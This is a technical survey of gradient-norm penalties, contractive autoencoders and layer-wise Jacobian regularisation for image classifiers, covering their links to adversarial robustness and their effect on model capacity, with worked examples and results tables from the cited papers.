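# Gradient-norm penalties for robust neural networks and their effect on model capacity

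## What are gradient-norm penalties and contractive training?

A gradient-norm penalty is a term added to a neural network's training loss that grows when the network's outputs, or the loss itself, change quickly as the input changes. Training then has to fit the data while keeping the fitted function fairly flat around them. Contractive training is a variant that applies the penalty to a hidden layer, so similar inputs end up with nearly identical internal representations. Researchers introduced gradient-norm penalties in 1991 and contractive training in 2011 to help networks perform well on data outside the training set. Since 2014, much of the interest has come from adversarial examples, which are inputs that someone has altered slightly to make a network get them wrong.

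### Classifiers, gradients and norms

Most of this work is on image classification, where the input is a vector x of d pixel values and the network f returns one score for each of K classes. The class with the highest score is the prediction. Training usually measures how wrong the scores are with the cross-entropy loss. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities, and the loss is −log p_y, where p_y is the probability of the correct class y. The loss is zero when p_y is 1 and grows without limit as p_y falls towards 0. Training changes the network's weights in small steps that lower the average loss over the training set. Backpropagation computes the derivatives for each step by applying the chain rule backwards from the loss through the layers.

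The same backward pass can continue past the first layer to the input itself. It then yields the input gradient, ∇ₓL, a vector with one entry per pixel that gives the rate at which the loss changes with that pixel. The Jacobian J is more detailed. It is the K × d matrix whose entry in row i and column j is the derivative of output i with respect to pixel j. The chain rule connects the two:

∇ₓL = Jᵀv, where v is the gradient of the loss with respect to the network's outputs.

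The input gradient is a weighted sum of the rows of the Jacobian, and the weights depend on how wrong the outputs are.

Calling a gradient or a change "small" requires a norm, which measures a vector's size. The ℓ1 norm is the sum of the entries' absolute values, the ℓ2 norm is the Euclidean length, and the ℓ∞ norm is the largest absolute value. In high dimensions, these norms give very different values. If every pixel of a 28-by-28 image changes by 0.1, the change has size 0.1 in ℓ∞, 2.8 in ℓ2 and 78.4 in ℓ1. The Frobenius norm of a matrix is the Euclidean length of the vector containing all its entries. *A Closer Look at Double Backpropagation* (Etmann, 2019) writes the squared Frobenius norm of the Jacobian as the sum of the squared ℓ2 norms of the outputs' gradients.

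### Adversarial examples and the attacks that find them

*Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy et al., 2013) showed that changes to an image that are small in Euclidean distance can produce large changes in a deep network's last layer. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) formally defines an adversarial example. If a classifier labels an image x correctly, then z is an adversarial example when it lies within distance ε of x, is a valid image (every pixel between 0 and 1), and gets its highest score in a different class. The number ε is called the perturbation budget, and it means little without the norm used to measure distance.

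The simplest attack is the fast gradient sign method, or FGSM, from Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. It computes the input gradient once and moves every pixel by the full budget in whichever direction raises the loss:

x + ε · sign(∇ₓL)

On MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, a budget of 0.25 gave a shallow classifier an error rate of 99.9%. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps of the same kind and moves the image back inside the budget whenever a step takes it outside. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) argued that PGD is about as strong as an attack can be if it uses only gradients of the loss.

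Even PGD can overestimate robustness, because some networks have adversarial examples but input gradients that don't help an attacker find them. Croce and Hein therefore built AutoAttack, which combines two versions of PGD that choose their own step sizes; FAB, another gradient-based attack; and the Square Attack, which queries the network's outputs and uses no gradients. They ran it on more than 50 published models and cut the robust accuracy (the share of inputs that a network still gets right under attack) of 13 of them by more than 10%. They proposed it as the minimum test for any new defence.

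The main alternative to gradient penalties is adversarial training, which perturbs training images to mislead the network and trains it on the perturbed images. Mądry and colleagues formulate this as a two-level problem of choosing the weights that minimise the average loss, where each image's loss is the highest that any perturbation within the budget can cause. Using FGSM as the attack, Goodfellow and colleagues reduced one type of network's error on FGSM examples from 89.4% to 17.9%.

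The Lipschitz constant measures a network's smoothness as the largest ratio of output change to input change over all pairs of inputs. If it is small enough, no perturbation within the budget can move the scores far enough to change the prediction. But a large upper bound on the constant does not mean that adversarial examples exist, as *Intriguing properties of neural networks* pointed out. According to the textbook *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024), the standard bound grows exponentially with the number of layers, while the slopes near a given input may be far smaller. Theorists still expect a smaller constant to bring more robustness, as in *Optimal estimates for the ℓ^p-Lipschitz constants of deep random ReLU neural networks* (2025). A gradient penalty acts on the local slope at the training images and does not limit the slope elsewhere. It may also reduce the network's capacity,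 which is the range of functions it can fit given its size and training constraints.

### Double backpropagation

The first gradient-norm penalty had nothing to do with attackers. Drucker and Le Cun (1991), in *Improving generalization performance in character recognition*, wanted a network that would read unfamiliar characters better, and they reasoned that a small change in the input should hardly change the output. They therefore added a second term to the quantity that training minimises. In current notation the objective for one training example is

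L(f(x), y) + λ ‖∇ₓL(f(x), y)‖₂²

where the penalty weight λ sets how strongly the second term counts against the first. Their own version used a quadratic loss. Ross and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Improving the Adversarial Robustness and Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks*, restated it with cross-entropy when they took the idea up as a defence.

The method is called double backpropagation because gradient descent must differentiate a penalty that already contains a derivative. *Scaleable input gradient regularization for adversarial robustness* (2019) describes two passes. The first computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, and the second differentiates the size of that gradient with respect to the weights. Etmann notes that Drucker and Le Cun derived the rules only for networks with a single hidden layer. Automatic differentiation has since made the method easy to program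 for any architecture, although the method takes some extra computing time.

In a longer paper, *Improving generalization performance using double backpropagation* (1992), Drucker and Le Cun reported significant improvements across several architectures and test sets, including architectures that had already done very well with ordinary training. The trained networks had smaller weights, and their neurons operated more often in the linear part of their range. Weight decay, an older method that takes less computation, also produces smaller weights, by penalising large ones directly. The two methods are roughly equivalent in a linear model but differ in a nonlinear one. Flake and Pearlmutter explain in *Differentiating Functions of the Jacobian with Respect to the Weights* that large weights in a nonlinear model do not always produce large derivatives, nor small weights small ones. A sigmoid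 unit's S-shaped response curve is steep in the middle and almost flat at both ends, so a unit with large weights can be very sensitive to one input and nearly insensitive to another. Weight decay penalises the unit equally in both cases, whereas double backpropagation penalises the network's actual slope at each training example.

However, it does so unevenly. With a squared-error loss, the vector v in the chain rule above is 2(f(x) − y), so v and the penalty both go to zero as the output approaches its target, even if the Jacobian is large. Seck, Loosli and Canu (2019), in *L1-norm double backpropagation adversarial defense*, concluded that the penalty has little effect on examples the network already classifies well unless λ is large. They suggested that a different loss might avoid this, but cross-entropy has the same problem. The formula for its input gradient in Croce and Hein multiplies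 the gradient of the correct class's score by (p_y − 1) and the gradient of every other score by that class's probability, and all of these factors go to zero as the network becomes certain of the right answer. Penalising the Jacobian of the outputs directly, as Seck and colleagues did, removes v from the penalty.

Another worry is that the penalty applies only at the training points, so a function could be flat at each of them and steep everywhere in between. *Gradient Regularization Improves Accuracy of Discriminative Models* (2017) addresses this with experiments on real and synthetic tasks, in which stochastic gradient descent (the standard training procedure) failed to find such solutions. This is reassuring about accuracy on ordinary test images but weaker evidence about attacks, because an attacker searches for the steep places, while an ordinary test image lands on them only by chance.

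On a research page from the early 2000s, LeCun credited double backpropagation with making networks smoother and therefore more robust to small distortions of the input. These were accidental distortions, such as a badly drawn digit.

### The contractive autoencoder

The other line of work starts from autoencoders, which are networks that learn without labels. An autoencoder consists of an encoder, which turns an input x into a hidden representation h = f(x), and a decoder g, which is trained to rebuild x from h. Around 2010, researchers often trained an autoencoder first and then used the encoder's weights to initialize a classifier. If h has more entries than x, the autoencoder may reconstruct x perfectly without extracting any useful feature, so some form of constraint is necessary.

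Rifai, Vincent and colleagues (2011), in *Contractive Auto-Encoders*, chose to restrain the encoder's sensitivity. Their objective, summed over the training examples, is

L(x, g(f(x))) + λ ‖J_f(x)‖_F²

where the loss L now measures the reconstruction error and J_f is the Jacobian of the hidden representation with respect to the input. For a single sigmoid layer, h = sigmoid(Wx + b), the penalty has a closed form. The derivative of the sigmoid is h(1 − h), so the derivative of hidden unit i with respect to input j is hᵢ(1 − hᵢ)Wᵢⱼ. Squaring and adding up gives

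‖J_f(x)‖_F² = Σᵢ (hᵢ(1 − hᵢ))² Σⱼ Wᵢⱼ²

Computing this penalty takes about as much computation as computing the reconstruction error. Training can make the penalty small by shrinking the weights, as weight decay would, or by pushing the hidden units towards 0 or 1, where hᵢ(1 − hᵢ) is close to zero and the sigmoid is flat. Rifai and colleagues found that on MNIST, 86% of the contractive autoencoder's hidden units were in these flat regions for a typical image, compared with 13% for an autoencoder with weight decay.

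By itself the penalty has a useless optimum, an encoder that gives every input the same representation. The reconstruction error rules this out, and the pull between the two terms gives the method its character. Take a handwritten 3. The training set contains 3s that lean, 3s that sit a little to the left, and so on, and the representation has to register these differences or the decoder could not tell neighbouring examples apart. Changes that hardly ever occur in the data, such as a sprinkling of grey over unrelated pixels, can disappear from the representation at almost no cost in reconstruction. The penalty pushes for flatness in every direction alike, and only the directions in which the data vary resist it. (The encoder and decoder share one weight matrix, which closes off a loophole: without that, training could scale the representation down in the encoder and scale it back up in the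 decoder.)

To check this account, Rifai and colleagues examined the singular values of the Jacobian, which measure how much it stretches or shrinks the input along its principal directions. The contractive autoencoder had fewer large singular values than the other models, as expected if it is sensitive along a few directions and insensitive along the rest. They also used each encoder to initialize a classifier with one hidden layer of 1,000 units. The table gives the classifiers' test errors on MNIST and on a greyscale version of CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, along with each encoder's average Jacobian norm before classifier training. The denoising autoencoders in the table learn to reconstruct a clean image from a corrupted one.

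| Autoencoder | MNIST error | MNIST norm (×10⁻⁴) | CIFAR-10 error | CIFAR-10 norm (×10⁻⁵) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contractive | 1.14% | 0.73 | 47.86% | 2.40 |
| Denoising, Gaussian noise | 1.18% | 0.86 | 54.81% | 4.94 |
| Denoising, masked pixels | 1.57% | 7.87 | 49.03% | 4.85 |
| Weight decay | 1.68% | 5.00 | 55.03% | 34.9 |
| No restraint | 1.78% | 17.5 | 55.47% | 44.9 |

These figures show a looser relation between contraction and accuracy than the strong correlation Rifai and colleagues saw in them. The contractive autoencoder has the smallest norm and the lowest error on both datasets, but the two denoising autoencoders have almost the same norm on CIFAR-10 and differ by nearly six points in error. On MNIST, the denoising autoencoder with masked pixels has a lower error than the autoencoder with weight decay, despite a larger norm. None of these tests involved an attack. Three years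 later, *Towards Deep Neural Network Architectures Robust to Adversarial Examples* (Gu and Rigazio, 2014) applied the idea to adversarial examples by extending the penalty to whole classifiers, in what it called the deep contractive network.

### Noise as a penalty in disguise

The Gaussian denoising autoencoder comes close to the contractive one on MNIST, and *Training with Noise is Equivalent to Tikhonov Regularization* (Bishop, 1995) suggests why. Bishop studied the effect of adding a fresh random vector to each training input every time the network uses it. Assume that the loss is squared error and that the noise has zero mean and variance η² in each pixel, independently of the other pixels, as Gaussian noise typically does. If we expand the network's output in powers of the noise and average the loss, the first-order terms cancel because the noise has zero mean. To order η², the average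 is the ordinary loss plus η² times the sum of two terms, one containing the squared first derivatives of the outputs and the other containing second derivatives multiplied by the output error.

The second piece is awkward, because it can be negative and is expensive to compute. Bishop showed that it drops out. At the minimum, the network's output is already within order η² of the average target for each input, so the error that multiplies the second derivatives averages out to almost nothing. Training with noise on n examples therefore leads to the same network as training without noise on

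(1/2n) Σ ‖f(x) − t‖² + (η²/2n) Σ ‖J(x)‖_F²

where t is the target and both sums run over the examples. The noise variance plays the part of λ. The penalty falls on the derivatives of the outputs, so it is a relative of the contractive penalty more than of double backpropagation, which penalises the derivative of the loss. With cross-entropy the result is similar, except that each squared derivative carries a factor 1/(y(1 − y)), where y is the output in question, so that confident outputs count for more. The equivalence needs small noise, plenty of data and a network flexible enough to come near the ideal solution. Applied to a denoising autoencoder, as Rifai and colleagues observe, it gives a penalty on the Jacobian of the entire reconstruction, encoder and decoder together, while theirs acts on the encoder alone, the part that the classifier goes on to use.

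Goodfellow and colleagues found that training on MNIST with random noise gave almost no protection against attacks, even when the noise was as large as the attack's own budget. Error on FGSM examples was 86.2% with one kind of noise and 90.4% with another, compared with 89.4% without such training. Their explanation is that a random vector has, on average, no component along the gradient, so most noisy images are no harder for the network than clean ones. This is stronger evidence against noise than against gradient penalties, because Bishop's equivalence between the two holds only for small noise, and a budget of 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1 is well outside that range. A direct penalty on the Jacobian can also be strengthened by raising λ, which leaves the images unchanged, whereas noise with a matching variance would soon make the digit unreadable.

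## How was the contractive penalty carried over to deep classifiers?

Gu and Rigazio developed the deep contractive network after another defence failed. They had trained an autoencoder to turn attacked MNIST digits back into clean ones and placed it in front of a classifier, where it repaired at least 90% of the errors. But an attacker who knows about the autoencoder can treat the two as one network and differentiate through both. Attacks on the combined networks needed only about half as much distortion as attacks on the classifiers alone. Gu and Rigazio concluded that the classifier's own training had to make it robust, through a penalty on how strongly its output responds to its input.

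### The ideal penalty and the affordable one

The natural way to extend the contractive autoencoder's penalty to a classifier with output y is to penalise the Jacobian of the output, and this was Gu and Rigazio's ideal objective:

L(t, y) + λ ‖∂y/∂x‖_F

where t is the target. They considered it too expensive to train. By the noise equivalence described above, they could have approximated it by adding very weak Gaussian noise to the inputs, but they expected that to take many passes through the data.

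The chain rule offered a cheaper route. If h₀ is the input, h₁ to h_H are the hidden layers and h_{H+1} is the output, then the Jacobian of the whole network is the product of the Jacobians of its layers, J = J_{H+1} ⋯ J₂J₁, where Jⱼ = ∂hⱼ/∂hⱼ₋₁. Each factor involves a single layer, so its norm has the same kind of closed form as the penalty in the contractive autoencoder. Gu and Rigazio therefore trained their networks on

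L(t, y) + Σⱼ λⱼ ‖Jⱼ‖_F

with a separate penalty weight for each layer. Ororbia, Kifer and Giles (2016), in *Unifying Adversarial Training Algorithms with Flexible Deep Data Gradient Regularization*, whose own method DataGrad penalises the gradient of the whole network, call this a shallow approximation.

The layer-wise approximation is stricter than necessary. The Frobenius norm of a product is never larger than the product of the factors' norms, so if every layer has a small Jacobian, the whole network does too. But the network can also have a small Jacobian when some of its layers don't. If one layer amplifies a detail that the next layer discards, the penalty increases even though the output is no more sensitive than before.

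### The tests on MNIST

Gu and Rigazio adapted the attack from *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. For each image x and target label l, it looks for the perturbation r that minimises

c ‖r‖₂ + L(x + r, l)

so it trades the size of the perturbation against the loss on the label that the attacker wants. They chose one value of c for each network, the one that gave the smallest perturbations while still fooling it on at least 99% of images. An attack like this has no perturbation budget and nearly always succeeds by design. What can differ between networks is the distortion it needs.

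Their formula defines distortion as the mean squared change per pixel, but the reported values make more sense as root mean squares, because a mean square of 0.084 would be about three quarters of the mean square of an MNIST image itself (about 0.11). If the values are root mean squares, a distortion of 0.084 is a Euclidean distance of about 2.4. For comparison, changing every pixel by 0.25, as in the FGSM tests above, moves an image a distance of 7.

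The table gives the results without and with the contractive penalty. The first two networks have two hidden layers of 100 or 200 units, the third is based on an autoencoder, and the last is convolutional.

| Network | Clean error, without | Clean error, with | Distortion, without | Distortion, with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| N100-100-10 | 1.8% | 2.3% | 0.084 | 0.107 |
| N200-200-10 | 1.6% | 2.0% | 0.087 | 0.102 |
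| AE400-10 | 2.0% | 2.0% | 0.098 | 0.106 |
| ConvNet | 0.9% | 1.2% | 0.095 | 0.106 |

The attack still fooled the penalised networks on every image, but it needed between 8% and 27% more distortion. The penalty also made three of the four networks less accurate on clean images. Their error rates rose only slightly in percentage points, but for the convolutional network this meant a third more mistakes than before.

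Training with Gaussian noise worked almost as well as the contractive penalty. When Gu and Rigazio trained N200-200-10 with noise added to the input and to every hidden layer, the attack needed a distortion of 0.099, compared with 0.102 with the penalty. Both versions had a clean error of 2.0%. Combining the penalty with input noise raised the required distortion to 0.108 and the clean error to 2.2%.

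Goodfellow and colleagues found that noise gives almost no protection, but they used a different measure. They counted errors under attacks of a large fixed size, whereas Gu and Rigazio measured how far an image had to move before it was misclassified. Noise raised that Euclidean distance from about 2.4 to 2.8, which would hardly matter against an attack that moves the image by 7. The contractive penalty raised it to about 2.9, so it would probably have done little better than noise against such an attack.

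### Complaints about capacity

Gu and Rigazio acknowledged that training on the layer-wise objective might not lead to the best solution for the ideal objective. They also wrote that it "limits the capacity of the neural network". They left it to future work to measure how much performance is lost by using the layer-wise form.

Nayebi and Ganguli (2017), in *Biologically inspired protection of deep networks from adversarial attacks*, made the same criticism more bluntly, writing that the contractive penalty "tends to limit the model's capacity to learn from data, degrading test set accuracy". They gave this as a reason for choosing a different penalty, which pushes neurons into the flat parts of their response curves, but they did not test the two penalties against each other.

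In *Robust Learning with Jacobian Regularization*, Hoffman, Roberts and Yaida (2019) also argued that the layer-wise form constrains capacity more than the end-to-end form does, and they cited later papers that had found lower clean accuracy and only marginal gains in robustness. They approximated the end-to-end penalty with a method that took about 1.3 times as long as ordinary training on MNIST. It cut the average Frobenius norm of the Jacobian from 32.9 to 1.1 and left clean accuracy essentially unchanged, at 99.0% compared with 98.9% without regularisation. This suggests that a network can become much less sensitive to its input on MNIST without losing accuracy, and that the layer-wise form may have caused Gu and Rigazio's losses in accuracy. The evidence is indirect, though, because the networks and penalty weights were different.

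### Why the layer-wise form is stricter

A linear network shows where the extra strictness comes from. Suppose two layers with weight matrices W₁ and W₂ and no activation functions compute W₂W₁x. The Jacobians of the layers are then W₁ and W₂, and the Jacobian of the network is J = W₂W₁ for every input. With squared norms, the layer-wise penalty is ‖W₁‖_F² + ‖W₂‖_F², which is ordinary weight decay.

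Many pairs of matrices have the same product, so the same function can incur different penalties. Suppose the network as a whole stretches one input direction by a factor σ, with the first layer stretching it by a and the second by b. Then ab = σ, and this direction adds a² + b² to the penalty. The sum is smallest when a = b = √σ, where it equals 2σ. The end-to-end penalty for the same direction is σ².

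The same reasoning applies to each principal direction of a matrix, whose stretching factors are its singular values σᵢ. The result is

min (‖W₁‖_F² + ‖W₂‖_F²) = 2 Σᵢ σᵢ

where the minimum is over all pairs with W₂W₁ = J. The sum of the singular values is called the nuclear norm of J. Scarvelis and Solomon (2024), in *Nuclear Norm Regularization for Deep Learning*, give a proof of this identity, which they trace to work from 2005 on predicting users' interests.

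Suppose two networks each have two inputs and two outputs. The first has J = diag(1, 1) and passes on both inputs unchanged. The second has J = diag(√2, 0), so it amplifies the first input and discards the second. The squared Frobenius norm is the sum of the squared singular values, which is 2 in both cases, so the end-to-end penalty is the same for both networks. The layer-wise penalty differs, and is at least 2 × (1 + 1) = 4 for the first network and at least 2 × √2 ≈ 2.83 for the second.

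The gap widens with depth. For L layers, the smallest possible sum of squared norms is

L Σᵢ σᵢ^(2/L)

as Tan, Gai and Zhang (2026), in *Deciphering Two Training Clocks in Grokking via Deep Linear Network Theory*, state in a slightly different form. The table applies this formula to the two networks.

| Layers | Cost of diag(1, 1) | Cost of diag(√2, 0) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
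| 2 | 4 | 2.83 | 1.41 |
| 3 | 6 | 3.78 | 1.59 |
| 10 | 20 | 10.72 | 1.87 |

In a very deep linear network, the cost is close to L times the rank of the matrix, which is the number of directions that get through, regardless of how strongly each one does. *Bottleneck Structure in Learned Features* (2023) derives this from the leading term of the formula's expansion for large L.

The difference is easiest to see in the price of a weak response to a new direction. Under the end-to-end penalty, a singular value of 0.1 costs 0.01, so faint sensitivities are almost free. With two layers it costs 0.2, and with three layers about 0.65. A network that has to draw many faint distinctions therefore pays far more under the layer-wise penalty, and it can save by dropping some of them and relying more heavily on the rest. This is a loss of capacity in a concrete sense, since the second network above cannot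 tell apart two inputs that differ only in their second entry. (Gu and Rigazio's formula leaves the norms unsquared and gives each layer its own weight. That changes the costs but not which of the two networks is cheaper.)

### How far the argument reaches in nonlinear networks

Part of this still holds when the network has activation functions. The Jacobian at each input is still a product of layer Jacobians, although the factors now change from one input to another. *On the Local Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep ReLU Networks* (2024) applies the corresponding inequality to networks of rectified linear units, or ReLUs, which output zero for negative inputs and pass positive ones through unchanged. At each input, the layer-wise sum is at least L Σᵢ σᵢ^(2/L), so responding to many directions at once still requires a minimum layer-wise sum.

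However, we can't tell from a lower bound on the weight norm which of two nonlinear networks needs the smaller norm, because either may need a norm well above the bound. The same weights have to work for every image, and an arrangement of layers that minimizes the norm for one image may not do so for another. *Bottleneck Structure in Learned Features* notes that there is no explicit formula for the least weight norm that a deep nonlinear network needs to represent a given function. Tan and colleagues extend their linear analysis to ReLU networks only for periods of training in which the set of active units for each training example doesn't change.

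Scarvelis and Solomon come closest to an exact nonlinear version. They split a function into two stages, f(x) = g(h(x)), and prove that penalising half the sum of the stages' squared Jacobian norms gives the same optimal value as penalising the nuclear norm of the whole function's Jacobian. The theorem allows g and h to be any smooth functions, with any number of values passed between them. A real network has a fixed width and can represent only some of these functions, so training may not come close to this ideal.

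A classifier can remain accurate even when its training strongly favours responding to fewer directions. A nonlinear network can respond to one direction near a handwritten 3 and to a different one near a 7, so it may respond to few directions at each image but many across the dataset. Scarvelis and Solomon want this behaviour, which resembles the contractive autoencoder's, and use their penalty to train image denoisers.

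In *The Geometric Structure of Models Learning Sparse Data*, Walker, Roddenberry and colleagues (2026) study datasets so sparse that a classifier can adjust its loss on each training example independently of the others. If the Jacobian and the constant offset at each example are bounded in size, the classifier with the lowest training loss responds there only to the direction of the example itself. They also prove that this classifier has the greatest possible local robustness within a class of models that excludes constant functions. Real image datasets may be too dense for the sparsity assumption to hold. In experiments on a subset of MNIST, networks moved away from this one-directional form as the researchers added more altered copies of the training images.

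The linear example therefore explains what the layer-wise penalty favours, but not how much that preference harmed Gu and Rigazio's classifiers. Training errors would help to settle this, because a network that lacks capacity should struggle to fit even its training examples, but Gu and Rigazio reported only test errors for the penalised networks.

### Layer-wise penalties in 2026

Two papers from 2026 brought layer-wise penalties back. Both use the name DREG, but for different formulas. The version closer to the deep contractive network is in Martnishn (2026), in *DREG*, which adds the following penalty to the loss:

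(λ/L) Σ_ℓ Σᵢ φ′(zᵢ)² ‖Wᵢ‖₂²

Here zᵢ is the total input to unit i of layer ℓ, Wᵢ is the row of weights leading into that unit, and φ′ is the slope of the activation function. As in the contractive autoencoder, a unit adds nothing to the penalty where its activation function is flat. The inner sum is the squared Frobenius norm of the layer's own Jacobian, so the penalty is Gu and Rigazio's with squared norms and the same weight, λ/L, for every layer. Martnishn does not cite their paper and describes the combination as underexplored.

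Martnishn compared DREG with four other regularisers and with no regularisation in 960 training runs on images, text, tables and heart signals. On clean datasets, DREG averaged 77.61% accuracy, compared with 77.39% for no regularisation and 77.56% for dropout, which switches off random units during training. DREG's advantage was greatest on small training sets. A light layer-wise penalty therefore need not reduce clean accuracy, at least in the small, fully connected networks tested. The experiments included mislabelled examples and noisy signals but not adversarial perturbations, and Martnishn warns against extending the results to them.

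The other paper does include an attack. Martnishn and Anderson (2026), in *Layer-Wise Derivative Controlled Networks*, propose an architecture called ChainzRule, in which each unit learns its own cubic polynomial as an activation function. Their penalty adds up the squared Jacobian norms of all the layers, but each Jacobian runs from the original input to that layer:

λ Σ_ℓ ‖∂h_ℓ/∂x‖_F²

All terms count equally, but the first layer's weights affect every term and the last layer's affect only one. This brings back the loophole that the contractive autoencoder closed by sharing its weights. Scaling down a linear network's first layer and scaling up its last can make every term arbitrarily small except the last, which is the end-to-end penalty. In the example above, this could bring the total penalty close to 2 for both networks, so this version does not inherently favor fewer directions.

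The penalty can still reduce accuracy. In Martnishn and Anderson's MNIST tests, ReLU networks trained with it lost 0.2 to 0.7 percentage points of clean accuracy, and the two widest networks lost the most.

For the attack, Martnishn and Anderson trained CIFAR-10 classifiers with identical convolutional layers and either an ordinary final section, or head, or one of about the same size that used ChainzRule. Clean accuracy was nearly the same. Under PGD with 10 steps and an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, the ChainzRule head was 1.04 percentage points more accurate, with a reported uncertainty of about 0.6 points. They report this difference but not the two robust accuracies, and they did not run AutoAttack. The heads also had different activation functions, so some or all of the gain may have come from the polynomials.

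## Why should penalising the loss gradient protect against attacks?

The contractive penalties rest on a general intuition that a network should respond less strongly to its input. A penalty on the gradient of the loss has a more specific justification, because for small perturbations it is nearly equivalent to training the network against the worst possible attack. *A Unified Gradient Regularization Family for Adversarial Examples* (Lyu, Huang and Liang, 2015) derives this result and shows which norm of the gradient to penalise and how heavily.

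### From the worst perturbation to a penalty

Lyu and colleagues started from the two-level problem that Mądry and colleagues later used for adversarial training. Its inner part is to find the highest loss that a perturbation δ within the budget ε can cause on an image x:

max L(x + δ) over all δ with ‖δ‖_p ≤ ε

This maximisation is hard, because the loss of a deep network is a complicated function of the image, with many local peaks. Lyu and colleagues therefore replaced the loss with its first-order expansion around x:

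L(x + δ) ≈ L(x) + ∇ₓLᵀδ

The first term does not depend on δ, so the attacker only has to make the inner product ∇ₓLᵀδ as large as possible. Doubling δ doubles the inner product, so the best perturbation uses the whole budget, and only its direction remains to be found. *Boosting Adversarial Training with Hypersphere Embedding* (2020) has a short proof of the answer. Write δ = εv, where v has norm at most 1. The largest possible increase is then ε times the maximum of ∇ₓLᵀv, and that maximum is, by definition, the dual norm of the gradient. The dual of the ℓp norm is the ℓq norm with 1/p + 1/q = 1, so the worst loss within the budget is approximately

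L(x) + ε ‖∇ₓL‖_q

This is ordinary training with a gradient-norm penalty, and the attacker's budget ε has taken the place of the penalty weight λ. Lyu and colleagues also give the perturbation itself. With g = ∇ₓL, pixel i changes by

δᵢ = ε · sign(gᵢ) · (|gᵢ| / ‖g‖_q)^(1/(p−1))

The exponent controls how evenly the attack spreads over the pixels. As p goes to infinity, the exponent goes to 0 and every pixel changes by the full ε, which gives FGSM. At p = 2, the exponent is 1 and the perturbation points along the gradient. As p approaches 1, the exponent grows without limit and the whole perturbation falls on the pixel with the largest derivative.

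Take an image with only two pixels, a gradient of (3, −4) and a budget of 0.1.

| Attack norm | Best perturbation | Predicted loss increase | Norm in the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ | (0.1, −0.1) | 0.3 + 0.4 = 0.7 | ℓ1 |
| ℓ2 | (0.06, −0.08) | 0.18 + 0.32 = 0.5 | ℓ2 |
| ℓ1 | (0, −0.1) | 0.4 | ℓ∞ |

Lyu and colleagues preferred p = 2. They found the ℓ1 penalty unnatural because it depends on the gradient's direction as well as its length. For example, it is 7 for (3, −4) but only 5 for (5, 0), although both have a Euclidean length of 5. The ℓ∞ penalty depends only on the entry with the largest magnitude. These are objections of taste, however, and the ℓ1 norm of the gradient is what measures the damage if the attacker has an ℓ∞ budget.

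The same ε allows a larger change in ℓ∞ than in the other norms, so the table doesn't show that ℓ∞ attacks are the most harmful. *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* (Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues, 2019), whose Lemma 2 is the dual-norm rule above, makes budgets comparable by setting the ℓp budget to the ℓ∞ budget times d^(1/p), where d is the number of pixels. In the example, this gives budgets of 0.14 for ℓ2 and 0.2 for ℓ1, and the predicted increases become 0.7 for ℓ∞, 0.71 for ℓ2 and 0.8 for ℓ1.

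The dual norm appears only for an attacker, because an attacker matches the sign of each pixel's change to the gradient, which makes the pixels' contributions add up. The first-order term averages out in Bishop's analysis of noise, but an attacker keeps it, and for small perturbations it is much larger than the effect that noise leaves.

For p = 2 the result is close to double backpropagation, but Drucker and Le Cun squared the norm. A squared norm pushes each gradient towards zero with a strength proportional to the gradient's length, so it acts most strongly on the images where the loss is steepest, while the unsquared norm pushes equally on short and long gradients.

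*UniGame* (2025) applies this argument to models that both interpret and generate images, adding the perturbation to an internal representation instead of to the pixels.

### What Lyu and colleagues tested

Lyu and colleagues computed δ from the formula, added it to the training image and took an ordinary training step on the result, without putting the penalty into the loss. This method roughly doubles the training time. Most of their networks used dropout and maxout units. A maxout unit outputs the largest of several linear functions. The table gives test errors on clean images. The first network treats the pixels as an unordered list, and its result for p = ∞ comes from Goodfellow and colleagues.

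| Network | Ordinary training | p = ∞ | p = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maxout, MNIST | 0.94% | 0.84% | 0.78% |
| Convolutional maxout, MNIST | 0.45% | 0.41% | 0.39% |
| Small convolutional maxout, CIFAR-10 | 12.93% | not tested | 12.28% |

The MNIST experiment with p = 2 used a budget of 1, chosen on an older type of network with sigmoid units. That network had an error rate of 0.93%, about the same as the maxout network with ordinary training.

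Clean accuracy improved in every case, whereas Gu and Rigazio's layer-wise penalty had mostly reduced it. The advantage of p = 2 over p = ∞ is much less certain. The two convolutional networks differ by two mistakes on the 10,000 MNIST test images, and Lyu and colleagues note that the other figure for p = ∞ had since fallen to 0.78% with a changed architecture and a different stopping rule.

Lyu and colleagues tested robustness by adding Gaussian noise to the test images, not by attacking the networks. With a standard deviation of 0.3 per pixel, the error of the convolutional MNIST network fell from 20.17% with ordinary training to 14.36% with gradient training. On CIFAR-10 the error barely changed, from 16.88% to 16.80%. Noise of this size moves an MNIST image a distance of about 8.4, but typically only about 0.3 along the gradient, so the experiment is weak evidence of robustness to an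 attacker who moves the image the full distance in that direction.

### DataGrad and the mix of clean and attacked images

Since Lyu and colleagues trained on perturbed images and never differentiated the penalty itself, they regarded their procedure as an approximation to the penalised objective. Ororbia, Kifer and Giles worked out the relation between the two. Their method, DataGrad, minimises

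L(x) + λ R(∇ₓL)

where R can be any measure of the input gradient's size, such as the ℓ1 norm or the squared ℓ2 norm. Ororbia and colleagues call it a deep extension of the layer-wise contractive penalty, because its derivative runs through the whole network at once. The resemblance is incomplete, though, because DataGrad's penalty, like that of double backpropagation, fades on images that the network already classifies well.

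Training needs the derivative of the penalty with respect to the weights θ, which double backpropagation computes exactly. DataGrad estimates it from two ordinary backward passes:

1. Backpropagate at x to get the gradients of the loss with respect to the weights and the input.
2. Find the direction u in which R increases fastest. For the ℓ1 norm it is sign(∇ₓL), and for the squared ℓ2 norm it is 2∇ₓL.
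3. Move the image a small step s in that direction, to x̂ = x + su.
4. Backpropagate at x̂ to get the gradient with respect to the weights there.
5. Subtract the first weight gradient from the second and divide by s.

This works because the order of differentiation does not matter. The rate at which the penalty changes with the weights equals the rate at which the weight gradient changes as the image moves along u. (*Scaleable input gradient regularization for adversarial robustness* later used another finite-difference scheme to train on ImageNet, a much larger set of photographs.)

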